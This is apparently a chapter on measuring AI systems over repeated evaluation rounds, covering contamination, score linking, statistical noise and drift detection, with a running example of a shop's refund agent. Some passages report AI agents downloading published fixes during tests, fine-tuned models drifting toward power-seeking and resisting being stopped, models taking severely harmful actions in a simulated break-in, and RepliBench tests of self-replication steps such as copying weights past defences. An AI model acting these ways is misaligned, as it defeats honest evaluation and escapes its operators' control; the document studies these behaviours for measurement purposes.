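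Best-effort scores are harder to compare across rounds than fixed-setup scores are, because a busy team may try less hard. Testers can limit this problem by recording the methods, staff time and money that went into each run. They should also retry the previous round's best method, so that if the score falls, they know the cause wasn't a failure to try that method.

### Which items to repeat and which to replace

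Anchor items keep the same wording in every round, so a change in their score cannot come from a change in the questions. But they become less useful over time, because the system may learn the answers or become so good that the items no longer distinguish a better version from a worse one.

Contamination means that test items or their answers reach the system during training or the test itself. In early runs by Liu and Han, the agents had web access, and in 71% of trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models they downloaded the published fix for the fault they were supposed to repair. The researchers discarded those runs and cut the network connection. A developer can also train towards a test without seeing any of its items. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks took humans between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025, and that their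 topics were public. A company could have improved its result by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to, though the post does not show that any company did.

Fresh parallel items help to detect contamination. They cover the same topics as the anchors at about the same difficulty, but the system has never received them. Before its second year, the shop could write 100 new questions, draw 50 at random for immediate use and seal the other 50. Because the split is random, the two halves should be about equally hard. If the agent answers 92% of the used questions a year later but only 80% of the sealed ones, and the gap is too large to be chance, it has probably learned some of the answers. Before using the sealed half, the shop would need to check it quickly for questions that a new warranty policy has made obsolete.

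Private items, which testers never publish, reduce the risk but don't remove it. The shop sends every question through the provider's API, so a question is strictly private only until its first use. Since November, the provider has also trained on the shop's conversations. Epoch discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

A gap between results on public and private items does not prove a leak. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports the effect of removing the public tasks, about 15% of METR's collection. Most models' time horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few AI research tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, simple checks found no sign of memorised answers, and the model also did well on similar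 tasks. METR suspects the result mostly shows how much a few tasks can move the estimate.

Items also wear out when models come to solve nearly all of them. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to choose tests that still separate better models from worse ones. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, cite stricter advice from a designer of programming tests, that the best models should score between 0.1% and 10% when a test is new. Even large collections saturate quickly. METR more than doubled its number of tasks of eight hours or longer in January 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* already called the new collection nearly saturated. Very hard items suit someone who tracks progress at the frontier. The shop also needs easy ones, because if its agent already fails most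 of a test, the score will hardly change when the agent gets worse.

### Linking two forms of a test

When testers replace some of the items, the anchors can connect the old form of the test with the new one. A simple method uses the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing that places systems and items on one scale:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer, P, is 50%. It rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and to 88% if it is two units higher. Rearranging the formula gives ability − difficulty = ln(P/(1 − P)). P depends only on this difference, so testers can set the zero point anywhere on the scale.

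Take a test with 100 anchors and 100 other items, all equally hard, and set their difficulty to 0. An agent answers 73 in each half correctly, so its ability is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. By the next round the provider has updated the agent, and the testers have replaced the non-anchor half with harder items. The agent now gets 88 anchors right, but only 50 of the new items. Its total has fallen from 146 to 138, yet the anchors put its ability at ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. Since it answers half of the new items correctly, their difficulty must also be about 2. The formula then fills in the two combinations that nobody ran:

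| | Anchors | Other items | Total of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent, old test (measured) | 73 | 73 | 146 (73%) |
| New agent, new test (measured) | 88 | 50 | 138 (69%) |
| Old agent, new test (predicted) | 73 | 27 | 100 (50%) |
| New agent, old test (predicted) | 88 | 88 | 176 (88%) |

The agent has improved on either form, although its raw total fell. In practice, items differ in difficulty, so testers use software to estimate the difficulty of each one from repeated attempts or from the answers of several systems.

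The method assumes that an anchor is as hard in the later round as in the earlier one. Suppose the agent's ability hasn't changed, but it has learned the answers to 20 of the 100 anchors. It now gets about 78 right instead of 73, and the formula shows a gain of 0.3 units that isn't real. Testers should check each anchor separately and remove any whose difficulty has changed very differently from the others'. They need to set the removal rule beforehand so that they can't discard results they dislike.

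The simple Rasch model also assumes that success falls off equally steeply with difficulty for every system. METR's time horizon uses nearly the same curve,

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t))),

where t is the time a task takes a skilled human, h is the model's time horizon and β is the steepness. With β = 1 this is the Rasch model, with ln h as ability and ln t as difficulty. METR normally estimates β separately for each model, but a single shared value predicted results on unseen groups of tasks best. That is some support for the simpler formula, at least on METR's tasks.

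The formula also shows why progress is harder to detect near a test's ceiling. A one-unit gain in ability raises the score on well-matched items from 50% to 73%. On items three units below the system's ability, the same gain raises the score only from 95% to 98%.

### Correcting the scorer or the calculation

A scorer, which may be a program, a person or another model, decides whether an answer is right. To change it safely, testers apply the new scorer to the stored outputs of both the baseline and the new round. For example, the shop's old program might accept only amounts written like "€45.00". The agent got 168 of 200 answers right in January, but only 150 after an update that made it write "45 euros". A corrected program gives 170 for the January answers and 169 for the new ones, so nearly the whole drop came from the format. A person should read the answers that the two programs mark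 differently (21 if the new one only changes marks from wrong to right), because the new program may be too lenient. Similarly, in METR's comparison of harnesses, the scoring code rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so METR marked those runs again.

If the judge is a model, its biases affect the score, as El Filali and Bedar point out, and its provider may update it between rounds. Testers can keep a set of answers that a person has marked, say 50, and have the judge mark them again in every round. Because the answers stay the same, a change in the judge's marks means that the judge has changed.

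Re-scoring stored answers works only if the question itself hasn't changed. In the January 2026 change log of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one problem had a faulty grader, so Epoch re-scored the stored solutions. Another had a mistake in the question. Re-scoring couldn't show how a model would answer the correct version, so Epoch reran that problem on every model that had scored over 10%.

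Stored results also let testers correct the calculation that turns individual marks into a headline figure. Until March 3, 2026, METR's fitting procedure penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. This inflated the time horizons of the strongest models. Most tasks are shorter than these models' horizons, so the calculation has to extend the curve beyond most of the data to find where success drops to 50%, and a flatter curve reaches that point at a longer task length. For example, if a model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks, the formula gives a horizon of 9 hours with β = 1 and 11.5 hours with β = 0.9.

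The correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models. No model had become weaker, and METR only had to refit the curves. Comparing an uncorrected figure from February with a corrected one from April would therefore have understated progress. METR also found that if Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its time horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, because better results on easy tasks make the fitted curve steeper. A headline figure can thus move in the wrong direction, which is a good reason to keep the results for each task beside it.

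### The overlap round

Sometimes testers have to replace a large part of a test because it is wrong or out of date. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human checks, Epoch released a second version on June 12, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, or 42% of the original 350. If each of those errors had caused the right answer to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician could have scored at most 58% on the first version. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), all models scored higher on the new version, and their ranking stayed similar. A tester who compared a model's May score on the old version with its July score on the new one would have seen an improvement even if the model had not changed.

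The remedy follows from a little algebra. Let A be a system's score on the old test and B its score on the new one. Testers who change the test just as the system changes have only A(old system) and B(new system). The difference between them is

B(new) − A(old) = [A(new) − A(old)] + [B(new) − A(new)].

The left-hand bracket is the change in the system, and the right-hand one is the change in the test. Both contain A(new), the new system's score on the old test, so the testers have to run the old test on the new system. If the old system still exists, they can run the new test on it instead. In the Rasch example, the first method splits the 4-point drop into +15 for the agent and −19 for the test, and the second splits it into +19 and −23. The points differ because the same gain in ability raises the score more on items near the agent's level. On the Rasch scale, the gain is one unit with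 either method.

Whenever the test changes, evaluators should run the old and new versions on the same system before retiring the old one. This is an overlap round. They should do the two runs close together, in case the provider updates the model between them.

METR carried out a large overlap of this kind for *Time Horizon 1.1*, which expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and moved to different testing software. To separate the two effects, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, but the software change explained only a small part of the overall shift. METR also estimated time horizons for 14 models on the new collection. The estimate for a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. No single conversion factor could have connected the old figures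 with the new ones, so an overlap round should include at least one weaker and one stronger system.

Delay makes this harder. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

An overlap round costs almost as much as two ordinary rounds, but small changes don't require a full one. When Epoch multiplied FrontierMath's token limit by ten in November 2025, it gave the test a new version number and reran only a selection of recent, strong models. The other models' scores remained valid as results of the earlier version.

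The furniture shop will need an overlap round when its agent answers 190 of the 200 questions correctly and the staff want harder ones. They should run the old and new question sets on the current agent and, if the provider still offers it, on the snapshot from the year before. If that snapshot is no longer available, only the current agent will have scores on both sets, and the shop should mark the break on its chart instead of drawing one continuous line.

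## Telling a real change from noise

Even when the questions, harness and scorer stay the same, two rounds of testing rarely give identical scores. If the furniture shop's agent answers 168 of the 200 questions correctly in one round and 160 in the next, the agent may have become worse, or the drop may be due to chance. Testers can estimate how much a score varies by chance. Before a round, they can calculate how large a change must be for the round to be likely to detect it.

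### Where the noise comes from

Some of the noise comes from the choice of questions. The shop's 200 questions are a small sample of everything customers might ask, and another 200 would have produced a slightly different score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example where the choice of questions is the only source of noise. Of 100 true-or-false questions, model A answers a random 50 correctly and model B a random 52. Each model's count has a standard deviation of about 5, so a gap of 2 is too small to show that B is better.

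Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same agent may get a question right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, combines both kinds of noise in one formula for the variance of an average score:

Var(average) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n.

Here n is the number of questions, x is the system's expected score on a question, and σ² is the variance of its scores around x. Asking every question K times and averaging the scores divides the second term by K and leaves the first unchanged. In Miller's example, expected scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. Asking twice reduces the total variance by a third, asking four times halves it, and further repetition can reduce it by at most two thirds.

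Testers could also reduce randomness by lowering the temperature, but Miller advises against this because it changes the system under test. In one of his examples, a lower temperature raises the same model's average score from 67% to 75%.

Even when both rounds use the same 200 questions, the choice of questions matters if the shop wants to claim that customers in general now get worse answers, because a change may happen to affect those questions more than others. The choice doesn't matter if the shop claims only that the agent now does worse on those 200 questions.

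The scorer and the server add noise too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, by Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University, measured both. A model acting as scorer labelled 600 replies twice and gave the same label 98.5% of the time. The scorer accounted for only 2 to 16% of the variability in comparisons between models. Most of the rest came from random variation in the answers, so adding questions would have improved precision more than using a better scorer.

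Results for one unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between servers. In one comparison, the gap shrank from 2.8 points to 0.3 when Kaplan excluded replies that took no clear position, so part of the apparent server effect may come from how the scorer treated unclear answers. The shop cannot choose its provider's servers, but it can spread each round of testing over several days.

### The standard error and paired comparison

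The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score. For answers marked right or wrong, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of answers. The shop's January score of 84% has a standard error of 2.6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from about 79% to 89%.

Suppose the agent gets 156 questions (78%) right in the next round. If the two rounds had used different questions, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or 3.9 points. The interval for the change would run from −13.7 to +1.7 points. Since it includes zero, the shop could not rule out chance.

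However, the shop asked the same questions both times, so it can compare the answers one by one. Say that b = 18 answers went from right to wrong and c = 6 went from wrong to right. The standard error of the paired difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(24 − 0.72) / 200 = 2.4 points.

The interval now runs from −10.7 to −1.3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The two scores are the same as before, but this calculation accounts for most questions having the same result both times. It requires each question's result from both rounds, which is another reason to store the raw outputs.

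Wang measured the benefit on more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points in an unpaired comparison to pass the usual 5% significance test. Either pairing the results or averaging several answers per problem lowers the required difference to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. As a rule of thumb, with one answer per question, the paired difference has about the same standard error as a single score. That gives 2.6 points for the shop, close to the 2.4 in the example.

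These formulas assume the questions are independent. If the shop writes six versions of each question about late deliveries, an agent that misunderstands the delivery rules will probably fail all six. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat each group of related questions as a unit. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On a mathematics test with 250 problems, each in ten languages, clustering nearly doubled the standard error.

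If each group contains m questions whose results have a correlation of ρ, the variance is about 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as for independent questions. With six questions per group and a correlation of 0.4, the factor is 3, so 180 questions provide about as much information as 60 independent ones.

### Null tests and minimum detectable change

Standard error formulas can leave out a source of noise, so testers should also measure the noise directly. In a null test, they take two samples from the same unchanged system and compare them as if they came from different rounds, so any difference is noise. Kaplan did this with 40 configurations on one set of questions. The two samples typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, which matches the 5% expected by chance. If 10 intervals had excluded zero, the standard errors would have been too small.

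A null test can also help the shop interpret its December result, in which 15 new errors cancelled out 15 new correct answers. If two runs of the same agent in the same week also disagree on about 30 questions, the changed answers in December could be ordinary randomness. If the runs disagree on only 8, the agent has probably changed despite its unchanged total. The shop should run several pairs on different days, since two runs an hour apart may miss differences between servers.

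The minimum detectable change is the smallest true change that a test would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a measured difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true change is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the test misses it about half the time, because noise is as likely to shrink the measured difference as to enlarge it. For an 80% chance of detection, the true change must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 standard errors in total.

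With 30 changed answers out of 200, the shop's standard error is 2.7 points and its minimum detectable change is 7.7 points. Halving the minimum detectable change would take four times as many questions. Detecting a change of 3 points would take about 1,300 questions.

The detection probabilities in the shop's schedule therefore depend on the size of the change. The quarterly run would detect a drop of 7.7 points 80% of the time, as assumed, but the monthly test with 50 questions would detect it only 29% of the time, less than the assumed 40%. The quarterly run would detect a drop of 4 points only 31% of the time. If the shop relied on that run alone, it would take about eight months on average to detect one.

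Miller gives a formula that includes repeated answers:

δ = 2.8 × √((ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n).

Here δ is the minimum detectable change between systems A and B, and ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between their expected scores. Each σ² is the variance in one system's score when it answers the same question repeatedly, averaged over all questions. K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers each system gives per question. In his example with 198 questions, ω² is 1/9 and each σ² is 1/6. Sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces δ from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited answers would reduce it only to 6.6, so beyond some point the tester needs more questions to detect smaller changes.

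Detecting a change in rare behaviour takes especially large samples. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misbehaviour rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%, with 80% power, requires about 4,000 independent replies from each model. Published rates of misbehaviour after harmful training are often below 1%, so many reported changes of this size could be noise.

A report of "no change" should include an equivalence bound, which shows how large a change could have gone undetected. The bound is the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. Statisticians use 90% because they test for a rise and a fall separately, each at the 5% level. The shop's December interval is 0 ± 4.5 points, so the shop can report that any change in the overall score was probably smaller than 4.5 points. If the shop had decided beforehand that it could tolerate a change of only 3 points, the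 result would be inconclusive.

### Kaplan's test with known amounts of drift

In a study dated October 2026, Kaplan created drift of known strength to find out how well a test detects it. He used two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no separate reasoning phase. He fine-tuned copies of each on 6,000 medical questions with answers, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. He used the copy trained only on correct advice as the reference, to separate the effect of harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

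The main questions, which were unrelated to medicine, tested whether a model would decline resources, access or influence that its task didn't require. They came in 30 groups of six wordings each, and Kaplan treated each group as one independent unit. Another 30 groups tested whether the model accepted being stopped or modified, and 35 single questions tested whether it refused harmful requests. A third model labelled the replies. Kaplan and an AI assistant checked 60 of them, and its labels matched theirs on 96% of the replies that took a clear position.

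The same 30 groups gave very different levels of precision. When Qwen reasoned first, it gave the desired answer about 95% of the time, and the test could detect a drift of about 3 points. Without reasoning, Qwen gave that answer about 85% of the time and Llama about 63%, and the smallest detectable drift was between 6.5 and 11 points. Much of the difference arises because right-or-wrong results vary most when the two outcomes are about equally likely. With the 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable change was between 11 and 23 points.

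The table shows the change in the share of desired answers to the main questions, in percentage points from the reference copy.

| Share of harmful training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

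With reasoning on, the copy of Qwen trained on 75% harmful advice was indistinguishable from the reference, with an equivalence bound of about 3 points. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30 points lower. A tight bound therefore applies only to the configuration tested. Inside the same copy, a reading associated with power-seeking had also moved 71% of the way to its level in the copy trained only on harmful advice.

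A small amount of reasoning hid most of the drift. In a separate experiment with the 75% copy, the drift fell from 21 points to 5 when the model could reason for 256 tokens, even though the limit usually cut it off before it had finished. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler, such as repeated dots, about 15 of the 23 points of drift remained, but this result is less certain.

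Kaplan considers several explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how Qwen answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also let the model's original safety training take effect. It also moves all the copies towards the top of the scale, which leaves less room for differences between them, but this cannot account for a 30-point gap by itself.

A preliminary test covered seven kinds of behaviour, including willingness to admit errors and resistance to pressure from users. The overall score did not detectably change after fully harmful training, but the score for declining unnecessary resources fell by about 18 points. Testers should therefore report a score for each behaviour as well as the overall score.

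The study has important limits. Its single author tested two small models whose drift he induced deliberately, and he did not test updates by commercial providers. He did only one training run for most of the training mixtures. For the tests of Qwen with reasoning, he ran the copies on different servers from the reference, so differences of up to 3 points in that column could come from the servers. When Qwen ran out of tokens before answering, he discarded the attempt and asked again, which may have hidden some of the drift. When he instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, the 75% copy showed a drift of about 4 points.

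Larger models may behave differently, but checking this takes little effort. The shop should test its agent with reasoning on and, if the provider allows it, with reasoning off, because the agent's reasoning budget can change between rounds.

### Three successes in ten, then six

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 successes in 10 attempts by a later version of the same model.

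The success rate doubled, but the evidence for a real change is weak. If both versions had the same success rate, the 9 successes in 20 attempts would split 3 and 6, or more unevenly, about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.37). After 3 successes in April, the newer version would have needed at least 9 in May for a significant result, since 8 gives p = 0.07.

The number of attempts needed per round to detect a rise from p₁ = 0.3 to p₂ = 0.6 with 80% power is

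n = (1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p̄ is the average of the two rates, 0.45. The answer is about 42, or close to 50 with Fisher's stricter test. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so 42 attempts could use 4.2 billion tokens.

The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version had never completed it. Even if AISI also made 10 attempts on that network in April, the p-value for this comparison alone would be 0.21. Both results suggest that the newer checkpoint was stronger, and AISI reasonably warns that a later version of the same model can change capability estimates. But the counts of completed attacks leave the size of the improvement very uncertain.

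Counting completed steps provides more information than counting completed attacks, which treats an attempt that stops at step 31 the same as one that stops at step 5. A step count can also show progress before any model finishes. In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

Suppose progress varies between attempts in a bell curve, and an attempt succeeds if its progress passes a fixed point. A rise in the success rate from 30% to 60% then corresponds to a shift of 0.78 standard deviations in average progress. Testers who measured progress directly could detect that shift with about 26 attempts per round, instead of the 42 needed if they recorded only success or failure. The real reduction would probably be smaller because the step count cannot exceed 32.

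The steps within one attempt are not independent, since an agent that fails at step 10 may never reach step 11. Ten attempts therefore provide 10 independent results rather than 320. AISI's chart shows the average and the range from the worst attempt to the best, but a range tends to widen as testers add attempts, so it cannot replace a standard error. If AISI published the step count of every attempt, outsiders could calculate the standard error themselves.

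### Repeated looks and false alarms

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of tests. With 20 independent tests of an unchanged system, that chance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The shop plans twelve monthly tests and four quarterly runs. If it also looks at refunds, warranties and deliveries separately, it will make well over 20 comparisons in a year.

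Comparisons with a single baseline are not independent. If the agent did unusually well by chance in January, every later round will tend to look worse. The shop can reduce this problem by running the baseline several times and averaging the results.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% level by the number of tests. For 20 tests, each p-value must be below 0.0025. This limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%, but the minimum detectable change rises from 2.8 standard errors to about 3.9. The shop would need nearly twice as many questions to detect the same change as before.

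Other corrections lose less power. Holm's method starts with the smallest p-value and compares it with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. For each later p-value, it divides by one fewer, and it stops at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. It finds the largest p-value within its limit and treats that result, and all those with smaller p-values, as significant. The example below uses invented results for five groups of the shop's questions.

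| Question group | p-value | Holm's limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Warranties | 0.011 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Deliveries | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Returns | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Discounts | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni's correction would flag only the change in refunds. Holm's method also flags warranties, and the Benjamini–Hochberg method flags every group except discounts. If an alarm only leads someone to read some answers, the shop can tolerate the Benjamini–Hochberg method's higher risk of false alarms. If an alarm would take the agent offline, Holm's method is a better choice.

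These methods work only if evaluators count every comparison they made, including those with uninteresting results. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies Holm's or the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to all pairs of models in a comparison, so users cannot correct only for the pairs they choose to report.

Looking at the results of one test before it is complete causes a similar problem. If the shop checks for significance after 50, 100, 150 and 200 questions and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, its chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 13%. Sequential tests avoid this because they use a rule that stays valid whenever the tester stops.

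### A test that allows early stopping

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a sequential test for changes in behaviour. The test needs answers from the baseline model and the current one, but not their weights. It also needs a scorer that gives each answer a number from 0 to 1, such as an estimate of its toxicity. The test keeps a running total called wealth, like the money held by someone betting that the two models differ.

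1. The tester sets the wealth to W = 1 and chooses a limit on false alarms, such as α = 0.05.
2. Both models answer a new prompt, and the scorer gives the baseline's answer a score b and the current model's answer a score b′.
3. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier prompts, converts each score into a number between −½ and ½. Its training favours high numbers for scores typical of the baseline and low numbers for scores typical of the current model.
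4. The tester multiplies the wealth by S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε, where ε is the tolerance.
5. If the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 here, the tester stops and reports a change. Otherwise the tester retrains the network with the new scores and continues with the next prompt.

For example, suppose ε is 0 and the network distinguishes the models well enough that S is 1.2 every time. The wealth passes 20 after 17 prompts. If the models behave identically, S is as likely to be 0.8 as 1.2, and one of each takes the wealth from 1 to 0.96. The average of S is at most 1 when the models are the same, so no betting strategy makes money on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the tester checks it.

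The tolerance, ε, allows small differences to pass. Dividing by e^ε reduces the wealth a little at every prompt, so a difference in behaviour must be large enough to outweigh the reduction. The test measures evidence that the distance between the two models' scores is greater than ε. This distance is the largest average gap, φ(b) − φ(b′), that any permitted network could achieve.

Richter and colleagues set the tolerance ε by measuring a difference they considered acceptable. In a test of toxicity, they used the difference between Llama3-8B and itself at different sampling settings, which was 0.0038. Over 1,000 prompts, that tolerance divides the wealth by about 45. All five versions they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks exceeded the tolerance, and the test detected each of them in every run of up to 4,000 prompts.

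With no tolerance, the sequential test detected even the least altered of ten deliberately corrupted Llama versions in almost 80% of runs, using up to 2,000 prompts. It needed fewer prompts for versions that differed more. For comparison, the researchers repeatedly applied the ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to unchanged models as data accumulated. It gave false alarms in 8.3% of runs for two of three models, while the sequential test's highest rate for any model was 4.2%. With 24 runs per model, that is a difference between two false alarms and one, so the sequential test's mathematical guarantee is much better evidence that it limits false alarms than this experiment is.

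The choice of tolerance can determine the result. In a translation test with larger models, the researchers set the tolerance, ε, to the difference made by adding worked examples to Llama3-70B's prompt, which raised its average translation score from 0.079 to 0.121. Another model scored 0.123, over 50% higher than Llama without examples, but the test detected no difference between that model and Llama without examples in up to 600 prompts. Someone who cared about that improvement would have needed a smaller tolerance. The distance is also hard to estimate. For two of the corrupted versions, the estimates kept rising as the researchers added data.

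The test detects a difference but does not show whether the behaviour improved or worsened, so someone still has to look at the scores. It depends on a scorer that can measure the behaviour, and it is not designed to find a change confined to rare inputs, such as those containing a hidden trigger phrase. If testers want a separate tolerance for each of several behaviours, the researchers suggest running parallel tests with a Bonferroni correction.

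The test would help the furniture shop most after a suspected model update, while the old snapshot is still available. The staff could send new questions to both versions and stop as soon as the evidence was strong enough. They would probably need hundreds of questions, more than the 200 they have, but a large difference might show up with fewer.

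## Testing for autonomous action

The furniture shop's agent can pay refunds without asking an employee, so a round of tests has to cover what it does as well as what it writes. Testers need to know how long a task the agent can finish without help, whether it has the skills to keep itself running without its operators (for example, by obtaining money or copying itself to another computer), and whether it takes actions that nobody asked for or allowed.

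Each question needs its own measure because the answers can change in opposite directions. After a series of accidents in its real tests, Anthropic (2026) tested several models in a simulated break-in exercise. Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of 150 runs, while its more capable successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33%. A tester who tracked only capability would have expected the newer model to behave worse. Even an agent that rarely finishes a ten-minute task can do harm, for example by paying the wrong customer.

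### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the current procedure:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as its length. If two people need one hour and four hours, the task is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours long.
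2. The agent attempts each task six times, within limits on tokens and time.
3. METR fits the logistic curve described earlier, in which the chance of success falls as the logarithm of the task length t rises, with steepness β.
4. The 50% time horizon, h, is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% time horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

On this curve, the odds of success are (h/t)^β. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so

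80% horizon = 50% horizon / 4^(1/β).

With β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. The flatter the curve, the further apart they are. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file as it stood on October 6, 2026, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) | 6.0 |
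| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) | 10.3 |

Opus 4.6 has twice GPT-5.2's horizon at 50% success but nearly the same horizon at 80%. Someone deciding how much work to delegate unchecked would see little difference between them. Even 80% is a low standard for paying refunds. Extrapolating Opus 4.6's curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 19 seconds, but METR doesn't report 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

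A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent with this horizon may also have much better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

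METR times people who have about five years of relevant experience on average but don't know the project. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new freelancer could do in two hours, and a long-standing employee might need less time. Most of the tasks involve programming, machine learning or cybersecurity and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents do worse on messier work that involves other people or has no clear measure of success.

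The latest addition to METR's chart, on May 8, 2026, was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned at the same time that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Of those 228 tasks, 31 take people at least eight hours, and only five take at least 16. With so few long tasks, a handful of results can change the estimate substantially, as they did for Opus 4.6, whose interval extends to 60.6 hours, well beyond the length of most of the tasks. If the next model's true horizon were twice as long as Mythos Preview's, the chart might not show it.

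Longer tasks would raise this ceiling, but timing three people on a single 40-hour task takes 120 hours of skilled work, even if all three succeed. In the meantime, testers can compare two models task by task, as described earlier, or track the 80% horizon, which is still well within the range of task lengths. A full measurement also takes METR at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 runs could finish in a day, but the software breaks, some tasks need repair, and reviewers have to check for cheating, which can change the measured horizon.

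The shop can use the same method on its own work. Its staff could time themselves on 60 old cases, from a three-minute question about a missing screw to a three-hour dispute over a damaged kitchen, and then give the same cases to the agent. If the 80% horizon rises from 6 to 15 minutes between rounds, the shop has some evidence about which additional cases the agent could handle, and it can't get that evidence from METR's figure for the underlying model.

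### The component tasks of self-replication

To sustain itself outside its operators' control, an AI system would have to obtain money or accounts, get a copy of its own weights, start the copy on another computer and keep it running. Testers can't responsibly let a system try all this on the open internet, so they test each step separately in closed environments.

*RepliBench*, which AISI published in April 2025, contains 20 groups of such tasks. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the groups, or in 9 when counting only the hardest versions of the tasks. Models could rent computers and copy weights past simple defences, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. AISI concluded that none of the five models it tested posed a credible threat of replicating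 itself in the real world, but it expected models to gain the missing abilities quickly.

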